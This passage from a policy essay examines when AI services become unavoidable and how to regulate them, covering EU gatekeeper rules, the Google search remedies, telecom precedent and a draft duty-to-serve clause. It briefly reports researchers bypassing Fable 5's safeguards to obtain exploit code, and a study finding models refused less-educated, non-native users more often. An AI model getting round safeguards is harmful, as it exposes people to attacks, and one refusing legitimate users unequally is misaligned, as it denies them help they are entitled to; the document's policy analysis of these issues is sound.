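These tests take time, and two careful officials could disagree about the result. The Digital Markets Act offers a quicker method. As Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Markets Act*, notes, it sets its rules in advance, so companies need to know beforehand whether the rules will bind them. The Act therefore presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets these numerical thresholds:

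- annual turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one;
- the same "core platform service", a category that the Act defines, in at least three member states;
- at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users of that service in the EU, in each of the last three financial years.

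The user threshold equals about a tenth of the EU's population. A company that meets the thresholds can still argue that its service is not an important gateway between businesses and their customers, as Microsoft did successfully for its search engine Bing in 2024. The Commission can also, after a market investigation, designate a service that falls below them, as it did that year with Apple's iPadOS.

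They have two weaknesses as a test of unavoidability. They measure size, so they miss the benefits contractor and any employer's compulsory software. They also apply only to listed kinds of service, and the list doesn't include chatbots or foundation models. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, points out that a company offering only AI therefore cannot become a gatekeeper, however important it is, unless its product fits an existing category such as search engines, browsers or virtual assistants. Scholars disagree about whether regulators can stretch those categories far enough or the EU must amend the Act.

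Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* reports that the European Commission's 2026 review left the list unchanged for now, on the ground that two years of experience was too little for broad changes. The Commission also did not change the designation criteria. It will assess whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, and it treats AI that is integral to a designated service as already covered.

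### Which AI services the EU has designated

By April 2026 the European Commission had designated seven gatekeepers and 23 of their services under the Digital Markets Act. The list in its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) includes Google Search, Android and WhatsApp, but no standalone AI service and no virtual assistant.

The Commission may next apply gatekeeper rules to cloud computing, on which many AI products run. In June 2026 it reached a preliminary view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure are gatekeepers even though both miss the numerical thresholds (The News International, *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Its reasons resemble the measures above. According to TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人，亚马逊、微软面临更严格审查*, the Commission cited the two companies' long-held lead, lock-in and high switching costs, and found that AI tools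 had become a deciding factor when businesses choose a cloud provider. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that the Commission had a draft of the final decision and planned to adopt it in November.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under a different law, the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and other risks from online services. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the threshold as 45 million average monthly users in the EU and says that ChatGPT must comply with the additional obligations by January 2027. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts ChatGPT's search users at 159.1 million, about three and a half times the threshold.

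The designation covers ChatGPT's retrieval of information, not its conversational functions (Stan, 2026, *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*). The Commission also did not have to find that anyone depends on ChatGPT. The law treats a service with that many users as capable of doing widespread harm. That is a sensible reason to require risk assessments, but it does not establish that people have no alternative.

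### Evidence on dependence and choice

Almost two-thirds of people aged 16 to 24 in the EU actively use generative AI tools, according to the European Commission. Some use of AI is hardly voluntary. When Google introduced AI Overviews in American search results in 2024, it provided no setting to turn them off, although users could choose a filter that showed only links. In 2025 Meta added a button for its assistant to WhatsApp that users could not remove. Both are signs of the companies' power to set defaults, but Google's matters more because skipping the written answer at the top of the page takes effort on every search, while the WhatsApp button is easy to ignore.

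The best-known market share figures cover business spending on access to foundation models. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimated the shares of this spending in 2025, which Ramzanali and Rajan report as 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI, 21% for Google and 8% for Meta. The sum of the squares of these shares, a standard index of market concentration, is about 2,830. Under American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

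The same data also support the opposite view. OpenAI held half the market at the end of 2023 and lost its lead within two years, so it does not look like a railway. However, the change doesn't prove that customers could easily switch. Spending on model access more than doubled between early 2024 and early 2025, so OpenAI's share could have fallen by almost half without any customers leaving, if new customers and new uses went elsewhere. Ramzanali and Rajan attribute part of the shift to AI coding agents, a use that barely existed when OpenAI led. Showing that existing customers can leave would require following the same customers over time.

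The price of using AI models has fallen steeply. OpenAI charged developers $30 to process a million tokens (fragments of words) with GPT-4 in March 2023, and $2.50 with its newer GPT-4o in August 2024. Lower prices make it easier for new firms to build assistants. They are also evidence against a monopolist overcharging its customers, although a dominant firm may also cut its prices when its costs fall.

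Open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters so that others can run them, offer a more direct way to avoid depending on a single provider. Ramzanali and Rajan list models from Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and OpenAI, and cite evidence that the gap in capability between open and closed models has narrowed. A company that runs such a model on its own machines does not have to worry that the developer will cut off its access. However, the licences of some popular open-weight models restrict large users. Narechania and Sitaraman call open-source development an imperfect substitute for other competition, given how the rest of the industry is organised. A developer with a free model still needs chips and, usually, a cloud provider.

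The evidence suggests that businesses choosing a model have several real options, at least before they build a product around one. It supports only a limited claim about consumers, because figures on business spending do not show how many people could stop using a particular assistant. Business models are still taking shape, but Arcep warns that investment costs, privileged access to data and ownership across several layers of the industry could leave users dependent on a few AI services.

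### Natural monopoly and short-lived leaders

Some scholars expect the choice of models to shrink because they think foundation models are a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and one cent to answer each question. One firm answering 100 billion questions has an average cost of two cents per question. If two firms each train a model and split the questions, their average cost is three cents. A firm that answers more questions can therefore undercut a smaller rival. Scarce training data and limited access to specialised chips also make it harder for new firms to enter.

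This argument is stronger when fixed costs make up more of the total. With a trillion questions and the same invented costs, the average cost per answer would be 1.1 cents with one firm and 1.2 cents with two, a difference that a somewhat better product could easily outweigh. But training costs may keep rising, which would strengthen the argument. Goldstein and Salib, as noted earlier, deny that the industry is a natural monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman's broader argument holds even if Goldstein and Salib are right about models, because a few firms also dominate the chips and cloud computing on which the many competing applications depend.

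Critics of regulation say that a leading AI company cannot exploit its customers for long if a rival may release a better model next month. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that such changes of leader could create a "serial monopoly", in which one company after another has monopoly power for the months after a major release. They think this may be more dangerous for application developers and end users than an ordinary monopoly.

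Short periods of control matter because a dependent business may not survive until the leader changes. A startup with four months of cash could run out before a six-month lead ends, and Windsurf had less than a week's notice. The stronger claim, that serial monopoly is worse than a lasting one, remains speculative. Ramzanali and Rajan base it partly on the idea that early advantages compound into durable control, but in that case the leaders would stop changing and the monopoly would no longer be serial. They also suggest that AI able to improve itself could entrench whichever company is ahead.

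The idea fits public contracts particularly well. Suppose the benefits office replaces its contractor every three years after a fair competition. The market for benefits software would look healthy because suppliers changed often, but claimants would have only one assistant available at any given time. Since no contractor would have lasting dominance, a duty that depended on it would not protect claimants, but a duty that binds whoever currently runs the service would.

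### Mistakes to avoid

The most common mistake is to treat popularity as dependence. ChatGPT has 159.1 million search users, but many of them may also use Google, and some may use ChatGPT only twice a month for something they could do without. A good survey would ask what they did the last time it was unavailable. A service with few users can also be hard to avoid. If a large employer in a small town imposes a screening tool, people there may find it harder to avoid than any famous chatbot.

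The price test can also miss a real monopolist. A company that already charges its most profitable price would lose too many customers to profit from raising it again. In the example above, such a provider with a 60% margin would expect a further 5% rise to drive away about 8.3% of its customers, which is over the 7.7% limit. The customers would appear to have good alternatives even though the provider had already used its power over them to raise the price. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court found that du Pont had no monopoly in cellophane because buyers could turn to other wrapping materials. The remedy is to start from the price or quality that competition would produce, though both are hard to estimate for a new product.

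Finally, the result of the test may become outdated. Arcep's chairwoman, Laure de La Raudière, fears that the internet will close gradually, under the guise of convenience. Convenience alone does not make a service unavoidable, but it can weaken the alternatives. If people stop visiting a local news site because an assistant summarises it, the site may shut, leaving fewer alternatives for someone who later wants to avoid the assistant. Similarly, if an office closes its telephone line because most callers have moved to a chatbot, the remaining callers lose an alternative. A regulator should therefore repeat the test on a fixed schedule, and whenever an organisation proposes to close another channel.

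## Whether to make the service avoidable instead

When people cannot practically avoid an AI service, the law can either impose duties on the provider or give people a way to leave, so that the provider has to treat them well to keep them. If people can leave, nobody has to define a fair answer or inspect millions of conversations, and people who want different things can use different services. But this approach protects only those who realise they have a reason to leave and can find an adequate alternative.

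### Defaults and the Google search case

The largest recent attempt to restore choice is *United States v. Google*. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search through exclusive deals with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) recounts his findings that these deals covered the access points for half of all searches and that Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022.

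The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) lets Google keep paying to be the default but limits each deal to one year. It also bars Google from requiring phone makers to install its search, browser or AI products in return for its app store, and from paying them to keep rivals off the phone. Judge Mehta included AI products that answer questions on a wide range of topics because, as he explained in the court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Google could otherwise carry its dominance in search into generative AI.

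The judgment also helps rivals build better products. Google must sell approved competitors basic data about the pages in its search index and some of the data it collects from users' searches, both at marginal cost. It must also supply them with search results under five-year licences. A competitor may use Google's results for at most 40% of its American queries in the first year and for a falling share after that, so it has to develop its own search engine.

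Mehta refused to order the sale of the Chrome browser, to require screens that ask users to pick a search engine, or to ban all payments for default placement. He feared that a payment ban would hurt the browser and phone makers that receive the money, though he could not predict how much. He also acknowledged that Google's ability to pay more would give these firms a reason to stay with it.

Suppose the default position on a phone earns the leading firm €30 a year but would earn a rival only €18 because the rival sells fewer advertisements. The leader can win the contract by offering €19, however often the phone maker reopens the bidding. Eight economists, lawyers and technologists suggest a compromise in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google Amicus Brief*. Google could pay for the default on at most half the devices in each of a partner's product lines, and the partner could sell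 the rest to someone else. The partner would lose little money if several rivals bid, but could lose a good deal more if there were only one serious rival.

The failure of Neeva, a search start-up, suggests that default placement matters at least as much as data. Neeva could answer 60% of queries from its own index, so the judgment's 40% allowance would have covered the rest in its first year. It closed within four years of launching its search engine, and the court attributed the closure partly to poor access to users.

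Both sides have appealed. The government again wants a payment ban but has dropped its request for a sale of Chrome. Google contests the finding against it and the remedies. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), supporting Google, argues that the forced sharing has no causal connection to the violations. The appeals court had not scheduled argument by 21 October 2026, though Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that both sides had asked for a date as early as 9 December. Google has also complained to the trial court that enforcers are demanding more than the judgment requires, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. So far, the case is better evidence of which remedies a court will order than of whether they work.

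The European Commission has ordered more extensive sharing by Google. Rival search engines and AI chatbots will get daily search records for five years at cost-based prices (Rijo (2026), *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). The sharing is due to start by January 2027 (Telecompaper, *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants*). In late September Google asked an EU court to suspend the order, citing privacy risks (The News International, *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026)).

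### What the 1996 Telecommunications Act achieved

The United States has tried forced sharing with its telephone networks. By the 1990s, long-distance calls were competitive, but in most places a single company, usually one of the regional Bell companies, still owned the wires to people's homes. A newcomer could not hope to win enough customers to pay for laying its own wires. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress therefore required the owners to lease parts of their networks to newcomers at low regulated rates.

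Nuechterlein and Shelanski (2025), in *Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy*, argue that the leasing rules cost a great deal and achieved very little. Both worked around 2000 at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which wrote the rules. A company could profit by reselling capacity on the old network without inventing anything, and both newcomers and incumbents had less reason to build new networks. The Bell companies did lose their dominance, but mostly to mobile and cable companies with their own networks. The share of American households with a landline fell from nearly 100% in 1996 to about 25%. Nuechterlein and Shelanski conclude that there are very few circumstances in which policymakers should force technology companies to share data.

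The history does not show that competition can succeed without legal help. Nuechterlein and Shelanski acknowledge that two other obligations worked well. Interconnection rules made the Bell System exchange calls with the long-distance company MCI, whose customers could otherwise have called only one another. Number portability, which the 1996 Act introduced, let people keep their telephone number when they changed companies. Mobile companies needed interconnection too, since few people would buy a phone that couldn't reach a landline. We also don't know how the leasing rules would have performed if courts had not repeatedly rejected the FCC's versions of them. And landlines took more than two decades to decline that far, a long wait for a customer with only one telephone company.

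Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, draws a different lesson in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026). He emphasises that large companies won in the end. After an antitrust case broke up AT&T, it largely reassembled itself through mergers, and local cable operators combined into a couple of national companies. Wheeler concludes that competition needs constant supervision. He wants an expert agency to guarantee access to computing power, AI models and distribution on non-discriminatory terms, and to deal with safety and consumer harm once the market is open.

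The two accounts are compatible on the facts. New networks broke the local monopolies, and mergers then reduced the number of companies that owned them. The disagreement is over whether compulsory access is worth its costs. In a 1999 case about the leasing rules, Justice Breyer thought that meaningful competition would probably emerge in the parts of a business that companies do not share. By that standard, access to a foundation model could be worth more than access to copper wires, because a developer can build a very different product on it. But a company that only puts its own name on someone else's assistant adds little more than a telephone reseller did.

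### Moving data, open protocols and users' own agents

The closest equivalent of a portable telephone number is the information an assistant has accumulated about its user. Saved conversations and contact lists are easy to export. Learned preferences are harder, because the old provider may store them in a form that a rival cannot use. EU data protection law lets people obtain and reuse data they have provided, but it does not clearly cover conclusions the provider has drawn from that data. A drafter could require a plain-language record of what the assistant has stored about the user, which the user could send directly to a rival.

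Nuechterlein and Shelanski point out that several large technology companies set up the Data Transfer Project in 2018 without a law requiring it, and suggest that pressure from regulators may sometimes be enough. A voluntary scheme is less promising if the company that people most want to leave can stay out of it.

Open protocols are shared technical rules that let different companies' systems work together. They are less necessary for connecting users of AI assistants than they were for connecting telephone users, because an assistant does not become much more useful when its owner's friends have the same one. People can also use several assistants at once. In 2003, the FCC relied partly on people's ability to use several messaging services when it dropped a rule requiring AOL to open its instant messaging service to rivals.

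Connections to other businesses matter more. Microsoft's Windows Phone failed partly because too few developers wrote apps for it, and a new assistant could fail for the same reason if shops and railways connected only to the two largest assistants. With a common protocol, a railway could build one connection and sell tickets through every assistant, but it would still be free to refuse any of them. Amazon, for example, sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users.

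The law can require a company to give users' own agents access to its service. Under the EU's Android decision, people will be able to have rival assistants act inside apps for them (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). Google warns that such access would bypass security protections. The risk is real, since an agent that can operate a banking app can also empty the account. But it is a better reason to set security conditions for every assistant, including Google's, than to reserve the access for Google. The law could require an unavoidable service to accept any agent that identifies itself, has the user's authorisation and does only what the user could do, with exceptions for fraud and overload.

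A right like this might help benefits claimants more than phone owners. If the office published a secure way to submit claims, an advice charity could run an agent that bypassed the contractor's assistant. People without access to such an agent would still need another way to claim.

### Separation and public alternatives

A stricter remedy would prohibit companies that develop foundation models from owning applications that compete with their customers' products. The 1984 break-up of the Bell System followed similar reasoning. Once AT&T no longer owned the local telephone companies, they had less reason to obstruct its long-distance rivals. Separation would have removed one possible motive for Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf, since Anthropic would have had no coding product to favour. The other possible motive would have remained, because OpenAI, Windsurf's reported buyer, would still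 have been a rival in models.

Separation also has drawbacks. Wheeler accepts that combining layers can make AI products safer, cheaper and better. American judges have been reluctant to order separation even after finding that a company broke the law. Mehta's decision on Chrome is one example. In another, a judge in Virginia refused to break up Google's advertising technology business and chose rules against self-preference instead, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*. Separation alone would also do little for consumers, because a phone could still come with only one assistant that worked properly.

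Governments could also fund an alternative. Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open model, in 2025. A public model gives developers something else to use if a private company cuts them off, and a public assistant could do the same for consumers. But keeping either good enough to be a real alternative would be expensive, and many people would distrust a government's assistant on political questions. A public alternative also wouldn't help the benefits claimants much, because they are already dealing with a public service and lack a way to use it without the assistant.

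### A right to reach a person or use another channel

Some laws already guarantee an alternative to using public services online. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, Americans can apply for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, online, by telephone, by post or in person. A Spanish law of 2015 lets most individuals choose whether to deal with public bodies electronically. In 2022 France's highest administrative court held that the government could require foreigners to apply online for residence permits only if it offered an alternative to those who could not complete the process online.

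The EU's General Data Protection Regulation contains a better-known but narrower right. It restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and in some cases lets the person demand human intervention. It does not cover what an assistant says in conversation. If the benefits assistant wrongly tells someone that an application would be pointless, the person may never apply, and so never receive a decision to challenge.

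A useful right would let claimants reach an employee who can file and correct a claim, and would date the claim from the day they first got in touch. Otherwise people who avoid the assistant could lose money by waiting. The cost need not be high. In the earlier example, the assistant was the only channel for 7,000 requests a month. If a tenth of those people asked for an employee and each needed half an hour, the office would need 350 staff hours a month, or about three full-time employees.

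### The risk of entrenchment and capture

Critics fear that conduct duties will protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Complying with a rule often costs a large company only a little more than a small one. If compliance costs two providers €5 million a year each, the one with 50 million users pays 10 cents per user, while the one with 500,000 users pays €10. Regulators can also come to favour the companies they supervise, a problem known as capture. The companies have much more at stake than any single customer, and they meet the regulator far more often. The history of the telephone industry gives this fear some support, since American policymakers treated the Bell System as a natural monopoly for decades and saw competition as wasteful.

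Careful drafting can limit both dangers. Duties that apply only to practically unavoidable services would spare most new companies, and a regulator that doesn't license entry cannot keep rivals out by denying them licenses. Restoring choice also requires regulators. The Google judgment relies on a five-person technical committee, security audits and yearly recertification of the competitors that receive data. The FCC took more than 100 actions, including rulemakings, to implement the 1996 Act. Companies have as much reason to lobby over who gets data, and at what price, as over how an assistant must behave.

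Competition does little for people whose intermediary someone else chose, such as benefits claimants or workers who must use their employer's software. The objection also assumes that competition could replace duties of conduct, but these people need either another channel or rules about how the system treats them.

### When to use exit, duties or both

Being able to leave a service protects users well enough on its own if they chose the service, can tell when it treats them badly, and can switch to a working alternative before they suffer serious harm. If any of these conditions is not met, duties should protect them as well. If an organisation chose the service for them, it should keep another channel open, and the system should still owe duties to its users. If users cannot detect a harm, a duty should prohibit it even if leaving is easy. If alternatives will take time to develop, temporary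 duties can protect users until the tests in the previous section show that they can leave.

For the invented phone assistant, the law should first make it easier for owners to switch. The manufacturer would have to let rival assistants use the wake word and act inside apps, and let owners take their history with them. Until those changes worked in practice, it would also have to justify suspending anyone's account. That duty could then lapse for most owners, but not for blind owners if only this assistant worked with their screen readers. The duty not to manipulate should remain for everyone, along with some limit on how far the assistant can favour the manufacturer's own services, because an owner cannot easily notice a bookshop that the assistant never mentions.

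The benefits assistant needs both remedies from the start. The office should reopen a telephone line and a counter, and accept claims from agents that claimants have authorised. Many people would still use the assistant because it is quicker, and they could not tell if it left out a benefit. The duties to serve and not to manipulate should therefore apply even if the other channels work well. The office should share the duty to serve with the contractor, since only the office can reopen the counter.

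## Writing a duty to serve

The drafter of a duty to serve has to decide who may claim service, when the provider may refuse, what it may charge, how good the service must be, how long it must continue, and what has to happen before the provider cuts someone off. A law that required the two assistants' providers only to "serve everyone" would leave most of this open, including whether they must serve a fraudster, a child or a man who threatens the staff, and whether a careless answer counts as service.

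### Who may claim service

The narrowest duty protects only people who already have an account. It would help a claimant the benefits assistant locked out halfway through a claim, but not one it never allowed to register. Since the office offers no other channel, its duty should cover anyone who wants to apply, including a daughter filling in her father's claim. The office can still reject the claim. A narrower duty makes sense for the phone assistant, because someone who hasn't bought the phone doesn't depend on its assistant.

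There is a good case for leaving out government agencies and large companies. They can usually find another supplier, and a powerful buyer could use the duty to attack contract terms it dislikes.

A duty to serve should treat delay as a form of refusal. In *Pejepscot Industrial Park, Inc., d/b/a Grimmel Industries–Petition for Declaratory Order* (2003), the Surface Transportation Board, the American railway regulator, found that a group of railways had broken their duty to serve by failing to quote a rate when a shipper asked for one. An AI provider could similarly avoid serving applicants by leaving their applications pending for months or repeatedly asking them to verify their identity. A deadline of, say, five working days for accepting or refusing an applicant would prevent this.

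### Refusing a request and refusing a person

An AI provider can decline a single request or shut out the person who made it. A claimant loses one answer if a benefits assistant won't discuss how to forge a payslip, but may lose the benefits that pay the rent if the provider closes the account. The law should therefore make it much harder for a provider to shut out a person than to decline a request.

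Railways have faced a similar problem with dangerous cargo. In February 2009 Union Pacific asked the regulator for permission to refuse to carry chlorine, which is toxic to inhale, 1,900 miles from Utah to Louisiana. Watson reported in *Shippers Oppose Petition By Union Pacific Seeking STB Permission to Decline Hazmat* that the Transportation Department and the Transportation Security Administration sided with the shippers, and that only one other railway supported Union Pacific. The regulator ruled that Union Pacific had to quote rates and carry the chlorine, according to Bulk Transporter's *NACD hails ruling affirming railroad's hazmat obligation* (2009).

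Railroads' duty to carry hazardous cargo was tolerable because other rules dealt with the danger. Gallagher and Tougas (2012), in *Apportioning Potential Liability for the Rail Transportation of Hazardous Commodities*, quote one shipper's argument that nobody had ever held a request to carry such cargo unreasonable if the tank cars met federal standards. A regulator could similarly set conditions under which an AI provider must accept a risky request, such as proof of the user's profession or a record of the session.

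The comparison has limits. A railway knows what is in the tank car and where it is going, whereas an AI provider often doesn't know who is asking, and anyone can copy an answer. Lawrence, in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, also notes that telephone networks passively transmit what their customers say, while an AI model produces the content. He describes how American mobile companies answer thousands of law enforcement requests a day, under statutes that set out what the police may ask for and when a judge must review it. That is good evidence that open access and security can coexist, but AI has no equivalent yet of the approved tank car. Until it does, a provider needs more discretion than a railway had over which requests to fulfill, but not necessarily over which people to serve.

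Union Pacific later tried to make shippers of toxic cargo cover all liabilities that were not its own fault. The Surface Transportation Board declined to find these terms reasonable, calling them too broad and poorly supported. A drafter should expect AI providers to try something similar, because a user who must accept unlimited liability may decide not to ask.

### Price, quality and continuity

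The benefits assistant should be free, since any charge would come out of the benefit. For a commercial service, the drafter can cap the price, require the provider to publish its prices, or require equal prices for similar customers. To set a cap, a regulator must estimate costs, which is difficult for a product that changes every few months. The other two rules are easier to check and probably sufficient unless everyone is overpaying.

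Safety checks raise the question of who should pay for them. *STB Rate Decision Disturbs Railroad, Shippers* reports that after the railway regulator ordered Union Pacific to repay some charges for carrying chlorine, chlorine producers still worried that railways might add the cost of crash-prevention equipment to shipping rates. Suppose an AI provider must vet 10,000 security researchers at €50 each. Charging the researchers would deter some who work alone. Spreading the €500,000 over 100 million users would cost each user half a cent.

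A provider could also accept everyone but give some of them a worse service. A rule of equal treatment would forbid that, but it would permit a benefits assistant that is equally bad for all claimants. An imposed service therefore also needs a minimum standard, such as a share of test claims it must complete correctly. Users should know when they are getting a substitute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one acceptable arrangement: when a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the company tells the user and passes the request to an older model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users thought Fable 5 itself performed worse after a relaunch in July. Such complaints are hard to verify unless the provider runs the same tests before and after each change and keeps the results.

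For continuity, the main choice is how much notice a provider must give before it withdraws a service. Ninety days might be enough for the phone assistant. The benefits contractor should have to continue its service until a replacement works. If its assistant fails on the last day for claims, the benefits office should extend the deadline.

### Notice and appeal before a cut-off

The best precedent on disconnection is the US Supreme Court's *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978). Willie and Mary Craft had bought a house with two sets of gas and electricity meters, and the city's utility sent them two bills a month. It cut them off five times in about a year for not paying. Mary Craft tried to find out what was wrong but got no satisfactory explanation. In a flyer sent with its final notices, the utility told customers where to get help with credit, but not that they could dispute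 a bill.

The Court ruled for the Crafts, six to three. Before cutting off customers, a public utility had to tell them how to dispute a bill and let them put their case to an employee with the authority to correct it. The Court didn't require a trial-like hearing. It reasoned that losing heat or water even briefly can endanger health, that billing mistakes happen, and that an informal meeting puts little burden on the utility. All three points apply to the benefits assistant, though the danger there is eviction.

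Memphis Light had to provide due process because the city owned it. Four years before that case, in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison*, the US Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to due process did not bind a private company with a state-granted electricity monopoly. In the United States, then, the Constitution would probably protect claimants against the benefits office. It might not bind the contractor, and it would not bind the phone manufacturer, so a statute has to cover them both.

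A duty to serve can also limit when a provider may cut off service. By the mid-1980s Maryland prohibited energy companies from disconnecting homes on freezing days. The equivalent rule for the benefits assistant would ban suspending anyone with a claim in progress or a deadline within the next month, except to stop serious harm.

### What a small error rate does to a large service

Suppose a service has 100 million users and 0.01% of them, or 10,000 people, abuse it. Its detector catches 99% of abusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. If the provider suspends everyone the detector flags, it will suspend 9,900 abusers and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about 9% of those suspended will have abused the service.

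Appeals after suspension would leave most of these mistakes uncorrected. If a fifth of the innocent people appeal and reviewers restore 95% of their accounts, about 19,000 people get their accounts back and 81,000 do not. If an employee instead checked every flag before suspension, with the same 95% accuracy for innocent people and abusers, the provider would suspend about 5,000 innocent people and 9,405 abusers, while 495 flagged abusers would keep their accounts. At ten minutes each, reviewing 110,000 flags would take about 18,300 hours, or eleven full-time employees for a year, which a company with 100 million users can afford.

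The calculation's weak point is that it assumes a single round of checks. A detector that ran every month, with independent errors, would wrongly flag about 1.2% of innocent users over a year, or 1.2 million people. Real errors tend to hit the same users, so fewer people would be flagged, but some would be suspended repeatedly. The provider also cannot always leave a dangerous user active while an employee reads the file, but it can switch off the function that creates the danger and leave the rest of the account working.

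In 2025, the big providers' consumer terms promised less than this. OpenAI's terms let it suspend users who broke the rules or whose use could cause harm, and offered an appeal through customer support. Anthropic's terms allowed suspension without notice, though the company had an appeals form. Google's terms came closest to the Memphis rule, with advance notice, reasons and a chance to respond where reasonably possible. None of the three guaranteed a decision by a fixed date. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms a free internal complaints procedure, but not users of search engines, and the Commission has classified ChatGPT as a search engine.

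### A draft clause and four hard cases

A first draft for a practically unavoidable service might read:

1. The provider must supply the service to anyone who asks for it and accepts the published terms, at a reasonable price and to the same standard as similar users receive.
2. The provider may decline a request if the law forbids it to comply, or if complying would create a real risk of serious harm. It must tell the user that it has declined, and must answer any part of the request that is safe.
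3. The provider may suspend a user only if the law requires it, if the user has not paid an undisputed bill, or if evidence about that user shows serious or repeated abuse.
4. Before suspending a user, the provider must give its reasons and let the user reply to an employee who can reverse the decision. In an emergency it may first switch off the functions that create the danger, but must offer this review within two working days.
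5. Published limits on how anyone may use the service do not breach this duty if they have a reasonable basis in safety, law or the system's reliability.

**A security researcher** asks the assistant to find flaws in a router's software, and a filter flags the request as an attack. Paragraph 2 lets the provider describe a flaw without writing the code to exploit it. Paragraph 3 works less well, because a researcher who makes ten such requests in a week could look like a repeat offender. Anthropic says it deliberately sets its filters to block requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A blocked request is therefore weak evidence of abuse, and paragraph 3 should state that blocked requests alone do not prove it.

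A minor may be unable to make a binding contract, so the words "accepts the published terms" could exclude a 17-year-old who has left home and needs housing benefit. The clause should let a provider adapt the service to a user's age, but refuse service because of age only where the law sets a minimum. It should also let adults correct a wrong guess about their age. If software mistook 2% of 50 million adults for children, a million people would need to correct it.

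**A person under sanctions** falls within the legal ground for suspension, but the provider should first check that it has the right person, since many people share names with someone on a sanctions list. It should also check what the law forbids, because sanctions that freeze someone's money often allow payments for basic needs under a licence. The benefits assistant might therefore lawfully accept a claim and pass it to an official. Paragraph 4 needs an exception for cases where the law prohibits telling the user.

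A patient asks how dangerous it is to have taken twice the prescribed dose of a painkiller. Someone planning self-harm might ask the same thing, and the assistant can't tell them apart. A flat refusal could delay urgent treatment. The assistant should urge the user to contact emergency services or a poison line at once and list warning signs, while leaving out details that would help someone harm themselves. The provider should never treat the question as abuse of the service, because people who fear losing their account may not ask.

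### Evidence of unequal service

A provider can treat every account alike while its model serves some people worse. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara of MIT and first posted in 2024, tested three models on factual and science questions, adding short invented biographies that varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% without a biography. The models are old and real users seldom provide a biography, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this happens today. They do show that a model can refuse the same question more often because of who seems to be asking.

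In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages to four models in ways that should not affect medical advice, such as adding typing errors, extra spaces or uncertain language. The changes made the models roughly 7 to 9% more likely to tell patients to manage at home. This matters for a benefits assistant because its users may write in a second language or on a cracked phone. None of the patients in the study would have received a refusal to appeal against, so compliance with the duty has to be measured by comparing the help that different groups receive as well as by counting suspensions.

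### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

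The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. It also added a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but stops more harmless requests. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests were right, the order did little to keep the capability from attackers, who could have used another model.

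Under the draft clause, Anthropic would have had a complete defence against claims by foreign users, because the law required the suspension. Suspending Americans' access is harder to defend, since the order didn't forbid serving them. Anthropic probably had no narrower option that Friday evening, but it had almost three weeks to find one. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that companies now need to consider controls for assessing users' nationality. Making everyone prove their nationality in advance would be a heavy burden to impose for an order that may never come. A better rule would let users prove their nationality after such an order to regain access.

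Most of these users may not have needed the duty, because Anthropic's other models stayed available. Businesses that had built on Fable 5 had more to lose. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that one customer, with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's legal powers. The Commerce Department had previously advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

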